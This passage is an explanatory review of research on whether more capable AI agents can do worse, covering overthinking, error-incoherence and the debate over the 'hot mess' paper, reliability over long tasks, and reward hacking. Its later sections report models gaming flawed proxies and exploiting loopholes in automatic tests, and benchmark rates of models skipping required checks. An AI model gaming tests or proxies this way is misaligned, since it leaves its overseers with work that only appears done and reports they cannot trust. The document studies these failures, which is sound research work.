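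Recognising a problem can also mislead a model. Gema and colleagues worded trivial questions to resemble famous paradoxes. One question gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models tended to apply the famous problem's complicated solution to the trivial question. Adding more distracting statements often made models, especially o3, more accurate, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

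In a third task, models predicted students' grades from details of their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict little. When the researchers added a few example students and their real grades to the prompt, the problem largely disappeared.

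What the results prove depends on how the researchers varied the length of reasoning. In some runs they asked for more or less reasoning, so a change in accuracy can reasonably be attributed to the request. In others they had each model answer a question five times without setting a length, then compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. Accuracy often fell more with longer reasoning in these runs. On questions with five distracting statements, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 dropped from 70 per cent for its shortest answers to 30 per cent for its longest, but no such pattern appeared when the researchers set the length. On logic puzzles, longer answers were consistently worse when the researchers didn't set the length, but Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and recovered as they raised its reasoning budget.

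A model may write more because it is already struggling with a problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that a version of R1 was less accurate on problems where it naturally wrote more, and suggests that it writes more when uncertain. Of 312 long answers, 71 per cent contained a phrase such as "wait" or "actually" that signalled a change of mind, and these were less accurate than the rest. *When More Thinking Hurts* treats this as further evidence of overthinking, but the same pattern would appear if hard problems caused both the changes of mind and the errors.

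Long reasoning can also be shallow. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues on "underthinking", in which models abandon one approach after another too early. When the models answered incorrectly, they used 225 per cent more tokens than when they answered correctly, and they switched between ideas far more often.

Even so, the runs with controlled budgets show that longer reasoning can cause errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each time a model rechecks its answer, a wrong answer has a 10 per cent chance of becoming right and a right one has a 2 per cent chance of becoming wrong. After enough rechecking, accuracy settles at about 83 per cent, wherever it began. The same habit could therefore help a great deal on hard problems, where the model might start at 40 per cent, but do harm on trivial ones, where it might start at 100 per cent. Distracting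 details would make the harm worse by raising the chance that a right answer becomes wrong.

Gema and colleagues chose their tasks to expose failures, so their results don't show how often this happens. On standard sets of arithmetic problems, the same kind of models stayed accurate as they reasoned for longer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that more reasoning generally helps, but that accuracy often rises with length and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports that Wu and colleagues found the best length becomes shorter as models become more capable. If so, developers who upgrade a model and keep the old reasoning budget may give the new one too much time. Likewise, the best stopping time for the agent that thinks twice as fast falls from 2.3 to 1.5.

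In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much reasoning comes too late to help. They cut each chain of reasoning off at many points, made the model answer 16 times from each point, and looked for the earliest point at which accuracy was highest. Across six fairly small open models and four groups of problems in mathematics, science and programming, 64.3 per cent of the reasoning came after that point. Accuracy was 9 percentage points lower at the end of the reasoning than at that point.

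The 9-point figure probably overstates the harm, because Guan and colleagues picked the best point for each chain in hindsight, and the highest of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck. More reasoning after the best point also did not always mean a larger loss of accuracy. On one set of mathematics problems, 79 per cent of the reasoning came after the best point, but accuracy fell by less than 2 points. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 17 points, though a smaller share of the reasoning came after the best point.

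### Thinking instead of looking

An agent can also spend its time imagining what an action would do when it could try it and see. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied about 4,000 attempts by 19 models to fix real software problems. It defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning without seeking or using feedback from the environment. An overthinking agent might keep planning without acting, issue a string of commands without waiting to see whether the first one worked, or declare the job finished without running a test. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 10 for this behaviour, without being told whether the fix had succeeded.

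Models with higher overthinking scores fixed fewer problems. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 points lower among other models. Reasoning models also had higher average scores, 3.5 against 2.2. These are correlations, and failure may lead to overthinking rather than the reverse, since an agent that can't understand the software may start speculating because it is failing.

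Cuadron and colleagues use "overthinking" to mean failing to check ideas against the world, and in their tests models did less of it when they were more capable or used more computation. In a direct comparison of reasoning effort, OpenAI's o1 fixed 29.1 per cent of the problems at high effort and 21.0 per cent at low effort, and its overthinking score was slightly lower at high effort. Smaller models also tended to overthink more than larger ones.

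However, the extra reasoning raised the cost of the runs from $400 at low effort to $1,400 at high effort. When the researchers ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it fixed 27.3 per cent of the problems for $800. Picking one of the two attempts at random would have fixed about 21 per cent, so the score helped to identify good attempts.

### Do newer models still overthink?

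Later models gain a lot from a little reasoning. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), a test of maze solving, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 12 mazes with no reasoning, 85 at low effort and 91 at medium. GPT-5.5 solved 15, 92 and 96 at the same settings. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested words such as "this" and "here", whose meaning depends on context. GPT-5.2's accuracy score rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at its highest setting. Several models' scores in that test rose overall but fell at some step along the way.

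More reasoning can also raise the level of difficulty at which a model starts to fail. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on questions about who stands in front of or behind whom, GPT-5.4 was 20.6 points more accurate with low reasoning effort than with none. With medium and high effort, it stayed nearly perfect up to a difficulty level of 1,024. With high effort at twice that level, it answered 94 per cent of the original questions correctly but only 65 per cent of equivalent versions.

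Among the newer results, *Reveree* (2026) shows the clearest decline. It tests how well agents reverse-engineer software, which means working out how a program works from the finished product. Anthropic's Opus scored 0.517 at low effort, 0.483 at high and 0.448 at extra high. These scores would match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, so each drop may be a single challenge. Two other agents did worse at medium effort than at their baseline and best at the highest setting. In the maze test, Claude Sonnet solved 6 mazes without reasoning and 2 with it, but it could hardly solve the mazes either way.

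In the newer results, more effort brings large gains at the bottom of the effort scale, small gains near the top, and occasional losses that could be due to chance. None of these tests repeats Gema and colleagues' questions about apples and oranges, so they don't show whether those distractions still mislead current models.

The rise in cost is much clearer. Sun and colleagues compared effort settings on tasks that a model solved at every setting, so extra reasoning couldn't improve the result. On one set of programming problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such a task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high, partly because the number of model calls almost doubled. In the most extreme case, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest. These results fall at the right-hand end of the curve in the table, where quality has stopped rising but cost keeps growing.

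Sun and colleagues also include the user's waiting time as a cost, valued at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. For the model GPT-5.6 Terra, waiting made up more than 80 per cent of the total cost at every setting they compared on Terminal-Bench. This assumes the user does nothing useful while waiting, so the cost would be much lower for someone who starts the agent and goes to lunch.

### Can an agent lose by having an ability it doesn't need?

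A simple reply to the argument that extra ability does harm is that an agent still has all its old options, plus some new ones, if it can ignore the new ability without penalty. If it chooses the best of them, it can't do worse than before. On this view, an agent that thinks for too long has a bad rule for deciding when to stop, and its designer should improve the rule and keep the ability.

The reply is valid, and it refutes the claim that greater capability *must* make a lone agent less functional. Guan and colleagues use the same logic to rank ways of stopping a model's reasoning. A system that can cap the reasoning at any length can also allow none or all of it, so with ideal choices it must be at least as accurate as a system that can only choose between none and all. In their measurements, full reasoning gave the right answer about 72 per cent of the time. An ideal choice between none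 and all for each question would reach about 73 per cent, an ideal cap for each question 76 per cent, and an ideal stopping point for each attempt 81 per cent.

The small improvement from 72 to 73 also suggests that these models rarely did much better with no reasoning than with full reasoning. Most of the possible gain came from stopping partway. But the ideal systems choose using advance information about how accurate the answers will be at each point. Guan and colleagues tested three real methods, one of each kind, and all fell short of what was possible.

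Other evidence also points to the stopping rule. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), larger models did worse than smaller ones on 7.7 per cent of benchmark problems. The paper attributes this to prompts that led the larger models to overthink, rather than to a lack of ability, because telling them to be brief could reverse the ranking. Sun and colleagues tried a rule that starts at the lowest effort and moves to the highest only if a check shows the answer is wrong. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0 to 88.6 per cent and cut its cost by 17.4 per cent, compared with always using the highest effort. Some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt, and the rule works only where something outside the model can reliably check the answer.

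Ignoring an ability often takes work, however, because an agent first has to recognise that it doesn't need it. When Sun and colleagues let models choose their own effort based on a task's description, they had no consistent advantage over choosing at random. An agent that can't tell easy tasks from hard ones will sometimes use its extra ability on easy tasks and fail to use it on hard ones.

Switching an ability off may not restore the simpler agent, either, and it could raise costs. With reasoning disabled, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls on tasks that it solved in 5.4 calls at low reasoning effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much. The model made up for the missing reasoning by taking more steps, and it had to reprocess the task's growing history at each step.

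An agent's earlier reasoning may also continue to affect its actions after it stops thinking. Language models read their earlier text before they produce the next step, and Cuadron and colleagues suggest that accumulated reasoning can outweigh new information from the environment.

Some abilities take up resources even when the agent never uses them. A more powerful computer adds weight to a robot and draws more power, and a larger language model needs more computing to answer even a simple question. Wooldridge and Jennings's overburdened programs had a similar problem, since the developer had to build and maintain every added component. The reply also depends on others not changing their behaviour when an agent gains an ability, but they often do when they know about it.

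## Whether more capable agents behave less consistently

An accountant who knows that her software always misses the second page of an invoice can check second pages. If the software makes a different mistake every month, she has to check everything. Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory implies that erratic mistakes become more prominent as agents become more intelligent. To test this, researchers borrowed a method from statistics for separating erratic mistakes from consistent ones.

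### Bias and variance

A bathroom scale that reads 2 kilograms too high every time has a bias. Another scale is right on average, but half its readings are 1 kilogram too high and half are 1 kilogram too low. Its readings have variance, which measures how far they spread around their own average. If we square each error, so that high and low readings don't cancel out, the two parts add up exactly:

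error = bias² + variance

The first scale has an error of 2² + 0 = 4, and the second has 0 + 1 = 1. Averaging ten readings would remove most of the second scale's error but none of the first's.

In its classical use, the formula describes methods that learn from data. Statisticians imagine training a method on many different samples from the same source and comparing the resulting predictions. Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth, and variance is how much the predictions change from sample to sample. A third term, noise, covers whatever is inherently unpredictable.

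*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) illustrates this with an invented town whose temperature over the year follows a polynomial of degree 3. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of varying complexity to samples of 30 noisy readings. Curves simpler than the true one had high bias because they couldn't bend enough. More complex curves had no bias, but their variance was high because they bent to follow the noise in each sample. A curve of degree 2 predicted better than a curve of degree 10, even though only the latter could match the true curve.

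### When a simple rule predicts better

The same reasoning explains how a simple rule of thumb can out-predict an elaborate method. One such rule, take-the-best, can predict which of two cities is larger. It checks clues, such as whether a city has a top-division football team, from most to least reliable. It stops at the first clue that separates the two cities and ignores the rest, whereas multiple regression, a standard statistical method, weighs all the clues together.

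Across 20 sets of data, take-the-best looked up 2.4 clues on average and regression 7.7. Regression fitted the data it was trained on very well, but take-the-best and tallying, which gives every clue the same weight, predicted new cases more accurately. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and nobody guessed it would do better.

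According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, the advantage of take-the-best is lower variance, not lower bias, because practically all its rivals can reproduce any pattern of answers that it can. The rivals estimate how the clues depend on one another, and with little data those estimates vary widely from sample to sample. Take-the-best ignores the dependencies. When researchers altered it to take them into account, its accuracy fell to the level of the more complex methods.

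Other researchers disputed how far this advantage extends. Chater and colleagues found that neural networks and other complex methods overtook take-the-best once they could learn from more than about 40 per cent of the cities. Brighton replied that Chater's team had tested the methods partly on cities they had already learned from, which favours methods that memorise. When he tested them only on new cities, take-the-best performed best at every sample size.

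Take-the-best doesn't always do better, however. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial worlds to compare it with the altered version that considers dependencies. The altered version did better where the clues were unrelated to one another, and take-the-best did better where every clue was strongly related to the answer. Variance explained the difference in both worlds.

This loss differs from the harm of thinking too long, because it would occur even if gathering information and computing took no time or effort. It depends on the environment and on how much data the agent has. A more capable agent can therefore predict worse if capability means using more information and computation. But if capability also includes knowing which method suits the data, the agent can choose the simple rule when that rule fits.

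### Asking the same question thirty times

Hägele and colleagues instead apply the formula to one trained model, asking it the same question repeatedly. Its answers can vary because language models choose words partly at random and because the researchers change the worked examples in the prompt. Here, bias means a consistent mistake, and variance means disagreement between attempts.

A model might give the same answer every time and still have high variance in the classical sense, because training it on slightly different data would have produced a different answer. So the success of take-the-best isn't evidence that larger language models are erratic.

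Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, each summed over all questions. It ranges from 0, where every error is consistent across attempts, to 1, where the errors come entirely from variation between attempts.

The researchers tested reasoning models current in mid-2025: Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For these, they usually asked each question three times with each of ten sets of worked examples, which gave 30 answers per question. They also ran the models 30 times on SWE-bench, where an agent repairs real software and automatic tests check its work.

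Other questions were about safety, such as whether a model would accept being switched off or having its goals changed. In one example, which the researchers chose because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

Their firmest finding is that variance made up a larger share of a model's error on questions it reasoned about for longer. Models also reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain this. To check, the researchers split each question's attempts into a longer half and a shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the errors in the longer half were much more incoherent. On SWE-bench, the same was true of attempts that took more actions.

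By contrast, giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that models with larger budgets are better at going back and correcting mistakes, but the companies don't publish how the budgets work.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 models showed no such rise. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

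Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The models had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. The models always chose their most likely next step, so variance here measured differences between starting points instead of random differences between attempts. Larger models finished closer to the bottom, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

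Combining several answers reduces error-incoherence. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging E answers cut variance to about 1/E of its original level and left bias unchanged. If bias² and variance are both 0.05, for example, averaging five answers cuts variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 50 to 17 per cent. An agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

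### The survey

The paper also reports Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey, which had 15 participants. Four of them came up with a list of 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and organisations. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the participants his hypothesis. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

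The survey measures what 11 people believed about these entities, and what their rankings mean depends on how the coherence question was worded. The question covered how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function, how consistent its goals are, and whether it avoids undermining itself. A commenter on RobertM's LessWrong critique of the paper points out that an entity can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Someone who runs a bakery, raises children and plays the cello has several unrelated goals but isn't undermining herself. A thermostat looks perfectly coherent, but it has only one simple goal. The participants may have noticed only that intelligent entities can pursue more things at once.

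### A larger share of a smaller error

Error-incoherence can rise even when a model improves, because it measures the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose an upgrade reduces bias² from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05. The error drops from 0.40 to 0.10, while error-incoherence rises from 25 to 50 per cent. The upgraded model is more accurate and varies less between attempts, but variance makes up a larger share of its error because bias² fell by a larger proportion.

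This is even clearer in the formula for SWE-bench. If an agent's repair passes a particular test in a fraction p of its attempts, the error on that test is 1 − p, bias² is (1 − p)², and variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence for a single test is variance divided by error, which equals p, the pass rate.

| Pass rate on one test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
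| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% |

The measure is more informative over many tests, because it shows whether failures are concentrated or scattered. Suppose two agents each take ten tests and fail 10 per cent of the time. One always passes the same nine tests and always fails the tenth, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other passes each test nine times out of ten, so its error-incoherence is 90 per cent. The first agent's developer has one fault to find, while the second agent may only need another attempt, provided that something can detect its failures.

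This arithmetic may explain part of the rise on hard questions. Larger Qwen3 models improved fastest on those questions, and a model that goes from always wrong to sometimes right becomes less consistent as it improves. The arithmetic applies only roughly, because Hägele and colleagues used a different formula for multiple-choice questions. It also can't explain the difference between long and short attempts, since accuracy was about equal in both.

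The variance column shows how an improvement can temporarily reduce consistency. Variance is highest when an agent succeeds half the time, so an agent that gradually goes from always failing to always succeeding becomes less consistent before it becomes more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency as one minus four times this variance, so the score also falls and then rises. This may be one reason smaller models often matched larger ones on consistency in their tests.

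### The argument over the paper

The paper drew several critical replies on LessWrong. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that readers will take "incoherent" to mean confused or self-defeating, although the paper measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would hardly ever go wrong, yet almost all of its error would count as incoherent, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

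Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepted the point about the broken model. On the other example, he said he would much prefer a model whose rare errors were inconsistent, because such errors would be less likely to add up to the steady pursuit of a harmful goal. He made an exception for a model whose developers had trained it towards a harmful goal.

They also disagree about model size. RobertM says that in most of the experiments, models became more coherent with size or stayed the same. With Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replies that two of the paper's three settings show a robust link between greater intelligence and greater error-incoherence. Those two are the survey and the small models on the bowl-shaped surface. The third, the only one in which full-sized language models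 answered questions, had mixed results, so his count does little to support a general claim about such models.

RobertM doubts that we can learn anything from the small models about a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals, since those models missed the target through lack of ability. Sohl-Dickstein answers that trends measured in toy systems have often held for much larger ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. He also argues that companies work hard to make their models fail less often, but make no real effort to change the mix of bias and variance in the failures that remain.

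Hägele and colleagues conceded part of the criticism. One of them wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They used "incoherence" in the abstract on the ICLR conference website but have since changed the term to "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post and called parts of it sloppy. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe "an inconsistent relationship between model intelligence and error incoherence", which is a fair description of their results.

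*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding about long reasoning. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one can make several look plausible. Longer attempts would then scatter over more answers, whichever model produced them. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. If this explanation is right, users should still expect more scattered errors from long attempts, but the questions would be the cause.

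In *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another critic argues that a single number lumps together failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The critic expects lost instructions to be the main cause in long tasks, and proposes testing this by repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the agent then gets it right. The post includes no results from such a test, but running one would help developers decide what to fix.

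### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) made a similar claim earlier about a different kind of reliability. The researchers compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM project. They tested the models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, and phrased each kind of request in 15 ways. They sorted the responses into correct answers, wrong answers and avoidance, which included refusals and replies that didn't address the question.

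Larger models, and models trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences, gave more correct answers. They also avoided fewer questions, often giving a plausible wrong answer where an older model would have given none. Models with this further training gave more wrong answers overall than those without it. People checking the answers often missed errors on difficult questions.

Whether such a change is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model gives 30 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 50 refusals, and a new one gives 70 right, 25 wrong and 5 refusals. If a right answer is worth £1 and a refusal nothing, the new model is better unless a wrong answer costs more than £8. The new model could therefore be better for trivia but worse for drug doses, where a wrong answer does more harm.

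Zhou and colleagues also found that the models made errors on questions that people find easy. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60 per cent accuracy even on the easiest questions. A person who sees a model correctly add two 50-digit numbers will reasonably trust it with 3,913 + 92, and may not notice when it gets that wrong.

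However, larger and further-trained models gave more consistent results when the researchers rephrased a question, although some variation remained at every level of difficulty. "Less reliable" in the paper's title refers instead to errors that users can't anticipate. All of these models are now old. In a document published alongside the paper, Zhou and colleagues collected examples of the same problems in somewhat later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these anecdotes don't show how common the problems were.

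### What agents can do and what they do dependably

A good result on one run may be a poor guide to the next. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 language models as tools for automating medical assessment, running each three times. Most were highly accurate whenever they finished the task, but several that did perfectly on one run failed completely on another. The paper also cites a study of leading models in which 83 per cent of rankings based on a single run put at least one pair of models in a different order from the ranking based on the majority result of three runs.

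We can compare what agents can do with what they do dependably by looking at how long tasks can be before the agents start to fail. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Its 80 per cent horizon is the length it completes four times out of five, which is necessarily shorter.

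In a simple case, the two horizons grow together. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of ruining its work at every step. It will finish about half of its 69-step tasks and 80 per cent of its 22-step tasks. If an upgrade halves the risk per step, these lengths double to about 138 and 44 steps. The agent can then do longer tasks dependably, although the gap between the two lengths has grown from 47 steps to 94.

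*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the 50 per cent horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80 per cent horizon. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that dependable performance is growing more slowly, but they come from different organisations at different times. Between the two estimates, METR corrected its method, which lowered its values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The estimates also depend on how METR counts runs in which a model cheats.

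Even at the slower rate, the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time would grow about sevenfold in a year. This is strong evidence against the idea that more capable agents generally become less dependable at the work METR tests. It doesn't settle Sohl-Dickstein's narrower question of whether the remaining failures are consistent, because time horizons are based only on how often agents fail.

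An 80 per cent success rate is also too low for many jobs. A company wouldn't keep a payroll program that failed one month in five. The agent with a 1 per cent risk of failure per step succeeds 99 per cent of the time only on single-step tasks.

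## When an agent gets better at pursuing the wrong target

An agent can be fast and reliable and still do the wrong job. People often can't measure what they want from an agent, so they reward something easier to measure, which researchers call a proxy. A proxy can work well while the agent behaves in ordinary ways, because it then rises and falls with the real goal. But a more capable agent can find more actions, and some of these may score well on the proxy and badly on the goal.

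Suppose a library wants people to borrow books and return them on time, and it tells a software agent to keep the number of overdue books as low as possible. The agent has three options, each with invented monthly figures.

| Action | Books lent | Overdue (the proxy) | Returned on time (the goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send no reminders | 500 | 40 | 460 |
| Email a reminder before each due date | 520 | 10 | 510 |
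| Set every reader's loan limit to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a library rewards an agent for reducing the number of overdue books. A weaker agent that can only send emails will send reminders, which is also the best option for the library. A stronger agent that discovers the loan settings will set the loan limit to zero. This reduces overdue books more than reminders would, but it makes the agent useless to the library, which can no longer lend. If the library had rewarded books returned on time, both agents would have sent reminders and the extra ability would have done no harm.

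Unlike an agent that overthinks, the library's agent is succeeding by its own measure and has no reason to stop, while its principal bears the loss.

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody tries to score well on it.

### Motorways, epidemics, insulin and an Atari game

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early controlled test of this mechanism in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more. Their agents worked in four simulated environments, controlling cars on a motorway, a city's response to COVID-19, a diabetic patient's insulin or the plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxies for the true reward, trained agents on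 them, and then scored the agents on the true reward.

Some of the proxies gave too little weight to something that mattered, such as smooth driving. Others measured the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time, and one covered only part of the road. To vary capability, the researchers mainly changed the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also tried longer training, finer control over actions and more accurate observations.

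As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases, it dropped suddenly at a certain size because the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues point out that extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted these drops.

One such switch happened on the motorway, where the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Smaller models let their car merge from the slip road, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped the car before it could merge. As an invented example, suppose the other 20 cars drive at 50 mph if the car merges and 60 mph if it doesn't. Stopping it raises the average speed of all 21 cars, including the stopped one, from 50 to 57 mph. On a ten-mile trip, the other drivers save two minutes each, or 40 minutes in total, so the average commute gets longer once the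 stopped car has lost more than that.

In most cases, these proxies were strongly correlated with the true reward, even in the behaviour of fully trained agents. A designer who checked the correlation before using the proxy would often have been reassured.

In two of the five cases, whether the larger model did worse depends on what the principal wants. The larger insulin models lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. Their treatment still cost more overall, so it was worse for a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment, but a patient with good insurance might prefer it. In the COVID simulation, the larger model imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored worse because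 the true reward also included the political damage from imposing restrictions before the public could see a reason for them.

With the other four proxies, larger networks did no such harm. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger models flew better and collected points for passing checkpoints, so they did better on both rewards. Another Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. It did no harm as the networks grew, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The same flaw can therefore cause harm when one kind of capability increases but not when another does.

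### Optimising against an imperfect judge

Chatbot developers can't ask people to rate every answer, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to score well on the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when this training goes too far in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate it.

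One of their methods, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one that the imitation rates highest. As n increased, the true score rose and then fell. It closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in the true score, d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones, α is the initial benefit and β is how quickly the benefit wears off. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and disappears when d reaches 5. The underlying model is the same throughout, so the extra search alone does the damage.

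In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger chatbot did no more damage than a smaller one. They compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the true score peaked at almost the same value of d for both. The gap between the imitation's score and the true score was also about the same. The larger model gave better answers overall, though it gained less from the optimisation. This result limits what we can infer from Pan's experiments, although it comes from only two model sizes.

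Selecting answers with an imprecise proxy can still raise their true score. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, and both the true score and the noise are normally distributed. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores then raises the true score on average, but by less than the proxy score rises. If the noise varies as much as the true score does, the true score rises half as much as the proxy score on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of error can't explain the fall in true score they observed.

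A proxy does more damage if it consistently overrates a certain kind of answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this by splitting the reward into a true part and a spurious part. The spurious part reflects something raters happened to favour that has nothing to do with whether an answer is acceptable. In the paper's example with two possible answers, the reward looks accurate during training, but optimising it makes acceptable answers less common.

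Sometimes most of the training effort is wasted. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that was trained to answer questions about charts but rewarded only for putting its answers in the right format. The paper reports that the model's reward rose 4.7-fold while its accuracy rose only 1.1-fold, so it still became slightly more useful.

How far developers can safely optimise depends on how well they have specified the target. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the amount of optimisation or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, whichever is smaller. If comparisons are the limit, increasing them from a thousand to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. More optimisation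 without more comparisons risks making the answers worse, so by this account developers who build a stronger optimiser also need a better target.

### Language models and tests with loopholes

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, ran an experiment similar to Pan's on language models. They trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of automatic tests with known loopholes. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80 per cent of these tests but less than 10 per cent of the complete set.

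Under the same rewards and training budget, larger models produced hacks more often. By the end of training, the rate was 8 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 per cent for one with 7 billion and 65 per cent for one with 14 billion. Longer training also did harm. The largest model's pass rate on the complete tests fell from 49 per cent about halfway through training to 12 per cent at the end, when it was passing 86 per cent of the flawed tests.

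Finished commercial models show no such steady trend. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step computing tasks that they could do honestly or by taking shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. The table shows some results for successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI, all released in 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
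| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |

Anthropic's models completed more tasks with each release, while their exploit rate rose and then fell to zero. OpenAI's rate rose from o1 to o3, but both models are in the group of frequent exploiters, and Thaman treats rankings within that group as only suggestive. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 per cent of the tasks, slightly more than o3, with no exploits.

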